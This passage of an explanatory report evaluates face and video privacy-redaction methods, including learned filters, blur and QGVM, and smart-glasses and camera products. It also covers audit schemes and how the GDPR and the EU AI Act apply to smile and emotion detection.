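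The toolbox includes one such method, DeID-rPPG, which is meant to hide the face in a video while keeping the faint colour changes that reveal a pulse. It left the pulse as readable as in unaltered video, but the recogniser still matched 95.0% of pairs. Blur at σ = 20 kept the pulse almost as readable and cut matches to 57.7%. Neither method was tested against a retrained recogniser.

*Evaluation of Human Visual Privacy Protection* (Abdulaziz, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2025) compares 11 methods, including two learned filters, SPAct and TeD-SPAD, which alter whole video frames so that software can still recognise what people are doing. It tests the altered pictures with a classifier for 18 private attributes and an object detector for people, vehicles and other things. The learned filters and a low-resolution method were among the most private, but they were also the three worst for detecting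 objects. Blurring, scrambling or blacking out only the people gave the best balance.

The test put the filters at a disadvantage on usefulness, because they were trained to preserve actions, not objects. It probably overstated their privacy, because the privacy classifier was trained only on unaltered pictures, while the object detector was trained on each kind of altered picture. A filter that changed the colours of the whole frame could therefore lower the classifier's accuracy without removing much private information.

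The results for single attributes support that suspicion. TeD-SPAD lowered the classifier's score for medical scrubs by 73%, more than any other method, and also did well on sportswear. But it lowered the score for a visible face by only 2.8%, and SPAct lowered it by 2.1%, while blurring the people lowered it by 5.7%. Much of the filters' good overall ranking came from their results on clothing and background.

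The classifier also ranked full replacement by computer-generated people as the least private method. It correctly detected a face, an age and a skin colour, but they belonged to someone who doesn't exist. Abdulaziz and colleagues acknowledge this problem with scoring visible attributes, which measures a leak only if the attributes are the real person's.

The fairest comparisons come from work described earlier. Pittaluga and colleagues' filter outperformed blur on both the task and privacy against retrained classifiers, but it was tested on photographs of places. Bendig and colleagues' learned noise outperformed plain noise in tests on gestures. On faces, the 2012 smile filter preserved smiles as well as the mouth-only crop did, but its privacy was tested only against human attackers.

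A test on smiles would not be hard to run. It could compare a modern smile filter, a mouth-only crop and several strengths of blur by training a smile classifier and the same gender and identity attackers on the output of each. The crop would be the most interesting comparison because no reversal model can invert it and it needs no training.

### Redaction chosen for a task

Blur and masking can also be fitted to a task without training a filter, by trying many settings and keeping the best. In *Only What's Necessary*, Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026) did this for software that detects unusual events in surveillance video. They tried blurring people, blacking them out, removing the background, lowering the resolution and keeping only every fifth or tenth frame. They also tried pairs of these methods.

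Each setting had its own event detector and privacy classifier, both trained on video altered in the same way, so neither was at a disadvantage. The detection score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unusual moment as stranger than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 50%. The privacy score is the classifier's average precision over attributes such as skin tone, gender and whether a face is visible, and a lower score means better privacy.

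| Video sent | Unusual events | Private attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.0% | 70.2% |
| Every fifth frame | 77.1% | 69.0% |
| People blurred | 75.6% | 62.4% |
| People blacked out | 68.4% | 59.1% |
| Background removed | 50.6% | 68.2% |
| Every fifth frame, people blurred | 73.9% | 61.4% |

Removing the background was the worst choice because it ruined detection and left the people visible. Blacking people out hid more than any other single alteration, but the privacy classifier still scored 59.1%. Much of that score presumably reflects how common the attributes are, along with clues in people's outlines and surroundings. If so, blurring people reveals only a little more than blacking them out. Detection is also much better with blurring.

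Aslam and colleagues recommend blurring people and keeping every fifth frame. Compared with blur alone, this lowers the privacy score by 1.0 point and detection by 1.7, so the choice depends on how much weight privacy and detection each get. Their measurements may understate the privacy benefit of dropping frames, because every test clip gave the attacker ten frames whatever the setting. Over a whole day, a camera that sends every fifth frame gives an attacker only a fifth as many.

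The search covers a handful of fixed alterations, while training a learned filter in effect searches among millions. But anyone can see what a blur does, and the whole table took only about a dozen training runs of ordinary networks. The comparison included no learned filter, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the simpler approach loses.

Zaree, Malayil and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs*, choose the redaction afresh for each picture and each question. Their system, QGVM, is for people who send a photograph to an online AI model and ask something about it. Before the picture leaves the user's device:

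1. A detector finds the part of the picture that the question is about.
2. Other detectors list everything that might be sensitive, such as faces, number plates, documents and text.
3. A small language model reads the question, without the picture, and judges which kinds of sensitive item the answer requires.
4. The system blacks out the other sensitive items and, for questions about a particular object, the background.

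If someone asks about the colour of a jacket, the jacket stays visible while the wearer's face and name badge are blacked out. The badge stays visible if the question is about what it says. Every pixel is either unchanged or black, so an attacker has no transformation to invert, but can still use the visible parts to help guess the rest.

When the question didn't require a face, a recogniser could identify 98.9% of faces in unprotected pictures and 4.5% after QGVM. Another method, which keeps only the regions relevant to the question, left 27.7% identifiable, but its purpose is to compress pictures, not protect privacy. On a different set of pictures, the online model answered 85.3% of questions correctly with QGVM and 77.5% with the other method.

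QGVM's decisions about what to show and hide are not reliable. Zaree and colleagues wrote pairs of questions about the same picture, one that needed a sensitive item and one that didn't. QGVM showed the item for the first question and hid it for the second in 69.6% of pairs, compared with 29.1% for cropping to the relevant region. On pictures containing private text, 15.3% of the text that should have been hidden was still readable.

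QGVM also cannot answer a question about a smile without revealing who the person is. The language model would have to mark the face as necessary for the answer, and the system would then send the whole face unaltered. QGVM can separate a jacket from a badge because they occupy different pixels, but the pixels around the mouth carry both the smile and part of the person's identity.

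## What products do and what outsiders can check

Google's smart glasses, which go on sale on 10 December 2026, offer a simpler version of what QGVM does. The wearer can ask Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about whatever the camera sees. In Google's announcement, *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*, Izadi (2026) lists face redaction among the privacy protections, along with indicator lights and encrypted data. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* that the glasses are designed to redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. Google also keeps these images out of the user's Gemini history, AI training and ad targeting.

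The redaction applies only to images sent to Gemini with a question. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a CNN report, says that it doesn't cover photos and videos that the wearer saves. Someone at the next table may therefore still be recognisable in the wearer's gallery, even if their face is redacted in the image that Gemini receives.

Neither report says whether the redaction happens on the glasses, the wearer's phone or Google's servers. If it happens on the servers, Google receives the unredacted faces first. Pogorelec adds that the glasses don't yet use Private AI Compute, Google's specially secured system for handling data.

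As described, this is coarse redaction, because it removes the smile along with the identity. It could hide a face very well if the software overwrites the whole face, but hair, clothes and surroundings remain, and the software can't redact a face it fails to detect.

Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) contains a vaguer promise. On all but the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, the recording light stays off when the wearer asks the AI about a scene. For these uses, Meta says it will take steps "like removing key identifiable information", but doesn't specify which information or how it will remove it. Meta leaves the light off because, it says, people would stop noticing a light that blinked at every AI question. That is plausible, but without the light a bystander can't tell that the camera is in use, let alone whether Meta has removed anything from the image.

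### A camera that sends features

The product closest to a learned filter is a camera from TeleAI, China Telecom's AI research institute. RFID世界网's *苹果摄像头* (2026), an article on a Chinese trade site, says TeleAI launched it in February 2026 for places such as public toilets, where ordinary cameras are unacceptable. The camera detects fights, smoking and falls, and can alert a carer within five seconds if an elderly person falls in the bathroom. The article says it extracts a feature vector from each picture, strips out details such as the face and clothing, and destroys the original at once. Software then draws a schematic picture from the vector.

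TeleAI's researchers describe the design in two papers. *A Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Behavior Recognition System via Edge-Cloud Collaboration* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera that produces the feature vectors itself and removes identity attributes from them. *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version gave users only written judgements, which left them without evidence in a dispute. A smile app that stores only one bit has the same problem. A schematic picture drawn from the vector may not settle a dispute either, because if the vector wrongly represents someone bending down as someone falling, the picture will probably show a fall.

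Both papers say that nobody can reconstruct the original pictures, and the second calls this mathematically impossible. That may be true of an exact copy, since a short vector can't determine every pixel of a photograph. But face-recognition vectors are short too, and they identify people. So even if a picture can't be rebuilt from its feature vector, the vector may still reveal the person's identity, gender or age. The second version also adds noise to the vectors, but an attacker might reduce the noise by combining many frames of the same person.

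The trade article also reports that Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, has built a very low-resolution camera into a chip's sensor hub. The camera can detect whether someone is nearby and roughly where their face is, but Qualcomm deliberately kept the resolution too low to identify anyone. This combines coarse redaction with on-device analysis. The article doesn't give the number of pixels, which matters because a restoration model in a 2024 experiment recovered faces from pictures of just 16 by 16 pixels.

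The closest product to a filter that keeps only the smile is still Google's face-detection kit. It lets an app send only the smile result, but the developer could also send the photograph.

No outside group appears to have published an attempt to recover hidden information from any of these products. Pogorelec describes Google's face redaction as a design intention and advises people to test it before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* advised businesses in July 2026 to wait for documentation and audit logs before using the glasses for sensitive work.

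### What an outside test would need

A tester who buys the glasses can't see the redacted images because Google encrypts the data on the glasses and in transit. This encryption also protects the wearer from eavesdroppers. For testers to check the redaction, Google would have to provide a test mode that saves each image exactly as Gemini receives it.

Without one, a tester could ask Gemini whether a volunteer is smiling, keeping the volunteer's pose, clothes and background the same. If the answers were right more often than chance, some information about the face would be getting past the redaction. Wrong answers or refusals would show very little, because Google could have trained Gemini not to describe faces it can see.

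With the saved images, the tester could count how often the software misses a face. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding no misses among n independently chosen faces is

(1 − m)ⁿ

If a detector misses 1% of faces, the chance that a test on 300 faces finds no misses is about 5%. A tester who finds none can therefore be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 faces. Detectors often fail on people who are in dim light, turned away from the camera or partly hidden by others, so the sample should include them.

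Even a low miss rate can expose many faces when a product is popular. EssilorLuxottica, Meta's partner, sold seven million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, according to KSL. If that many wearers each asked about a scene with one bystander once a day, a 1% miss rate would expose 70,000 faces daily.

Testing TeleAI's camera would take more work, because the tester would need to retrain attack models for gender, age and identity. A few sample outputs would not be enough for that, so the company would have to let the tester record volunteers with the camera, ideally on several days, and collect the vectors. The result would apply only to the software version tested.

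Testing a camera's output can't show that it destroyed the original picture, because keeping a secret copy doesn't change the output. An inspector would have to examine the camera's software and memory, confirm that the cameras in use run the same software, and monitor everything they transmit. A later update could still start saving pictures. Cameras that use a mask to filter light before it reaches the sensor avoid part of this problem because they never record an ordinary picture, but someone still has to check which mask is installed.

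### Spot audits for camera operators

Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has proposed a way to police the data that leaves an AI camera system. He designed it for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously (Zorz, 2026, *Who watches the AI watching your street?*). Each municipality would run its own AI systems behind a firewall managed by an independent body called the Recorder.

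Before releasing any output, the operator would declare which cameras it came from, what period it covers and what it is for. The Recorder would check whether the rules allow that purpose and enter its decision in a tamper-resistant ledger. It would have no decryption keys and could not see the data, so people would not have to trust another party with their footage.

It also couldn't verify that a declaration was true. An operator could ask for footage to find a missing child and then use it for something else. Unannounced audits are meant to catch this by comparing the declaration with what the operator released. Penalties could include fines or other administrative measures, criminal liability and publication of the violation.

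Fujii told Zorz that the expected cost of being caught should exceed the expected benefit of misuse. For a single release, this means

chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects the misuse × penalty > gain from the misuse

Suppose an operator can gain €10,000 by misusing one release, and auditors check 2% of releases. The penalty has to exceed €500,000 if auditors detect every false declaration they check, or €1 million if they detect only half. Fujii would adjust the audit rate and penalty with experience rather than set the same ones for all cases.

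How easily an auditor could detect a leak from a smile filter would depend heavily on the form of the output. If the operator declared a daily smile count, the auditor can easily check that it released a single number. If the operator released feature vectors, the auditor would have to train attack models to find out whether the vectors also reveal identity or gender. A spot audit that only compared file types with declarations would miss the kind of leak that Song and Shmatikov found in their gender classifiers.

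The system also can't show that an operator deleted the originals, since it monitors the data that leaves and Fujii's design relies on encrypted storage. An operator who bypassed the firewall would leave no record in the ledger, so catching them would depend on ordinary security measures. The Recorder could also come under the influence of the operators it oversees. Fujii suggests that a judicial institution, or a body between the courts and the administration, could serve as the Recorder, but has not named an existing one.

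### EU rules on filtered faces

In the EU, data-protection authorities already have some of the powers such an auditor would need. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows them to audit a company, demand information from it and gain access to its premises and equipment. Individuals have a narrower right under Article 15 to obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Volunteers could use this right to collect their own filtered pictures or vectors for a test. If the company can show that it doesn't know whose data is whose, the volunteers may first have to supply information that identifies their records.

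Two rules in Article 5 of the GDPR affect a smile app. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later uses incompatible with those purposes. Under data minimisation, a company that needs only a daily smile count would have trouble justifying a collection of face pictures, even filtered ones. If people have to label the smiles, the company may need viewable pictures, but perhaps not the rest of the face.

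Purpose limitation makes incompatible uses of data illegal, and a filter can go further by making some of them technically impossible. With suitable safeguards, the law treats further processing for scientific research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose.

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a smile bit stored under a customer's name is personal data, however little it reveals about the face. Under Recital 26, whether data without a name is personal depends on all the means that the company or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use to identify the person, given the cost and time required, the available technology and technological developments. Retrained attackers are therefore legally relevant, especially if they have a short list of candidates, because a vector that an attacker can match to a staff directory is hard to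 call anonymous.

The same data can be personal for one company and not for another. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered comments that an EU banking authority had sent to the consulting firm Deloitte. The authority had replaced the writers' names with codes and kept the key. The court held that coded data isn't automatically personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people it came from. But the authority could still identify the writers, so it had to tell them who would receive their data.

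An app company that keeps customer accounts is in the authority's position, and a cloud provider that receives only unnamed vectors might be in Deloitte's. The comparison with Deloitte is weaker because a feature vector may contain a lot of information about a person's face, while a random code contains none. The cloud provider could claim the same treatment as Deloitte only if it had no reasonable way to identify people, either by recovering the missing names or by attacking the vectors.

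The GDPR still applies to a camera that records an identifiable face and deletes the picture a moment later, because the regulation's definition of processing includes both collecting and erasing personal data.

### Smiles and emotions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes detecting a smile from inferring what the person feels. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Recital 18 excludes the "mere detection of readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", such as a smile, unless someone uses them to identify or infer an emotion.

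An app that only counts smiles is therefore outside the definition. If a shop used that count to estimate how happy its customers were, it would probably be using emotion recognition. Hiding the customers' identities from the shop might not change this, because the camera's software would still start with images of their faces, and the Act includes facial images in its definition of biometric data.

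Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre could not lawfully use a smile filter to score how cheerful its employees feel, even if the filter hid everything else about them. Elsewhere, Article 50 has generally required organisations since 2 August 2026 to tell people when they are exposed to an emotion recognition system.

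The Act also classifies permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.
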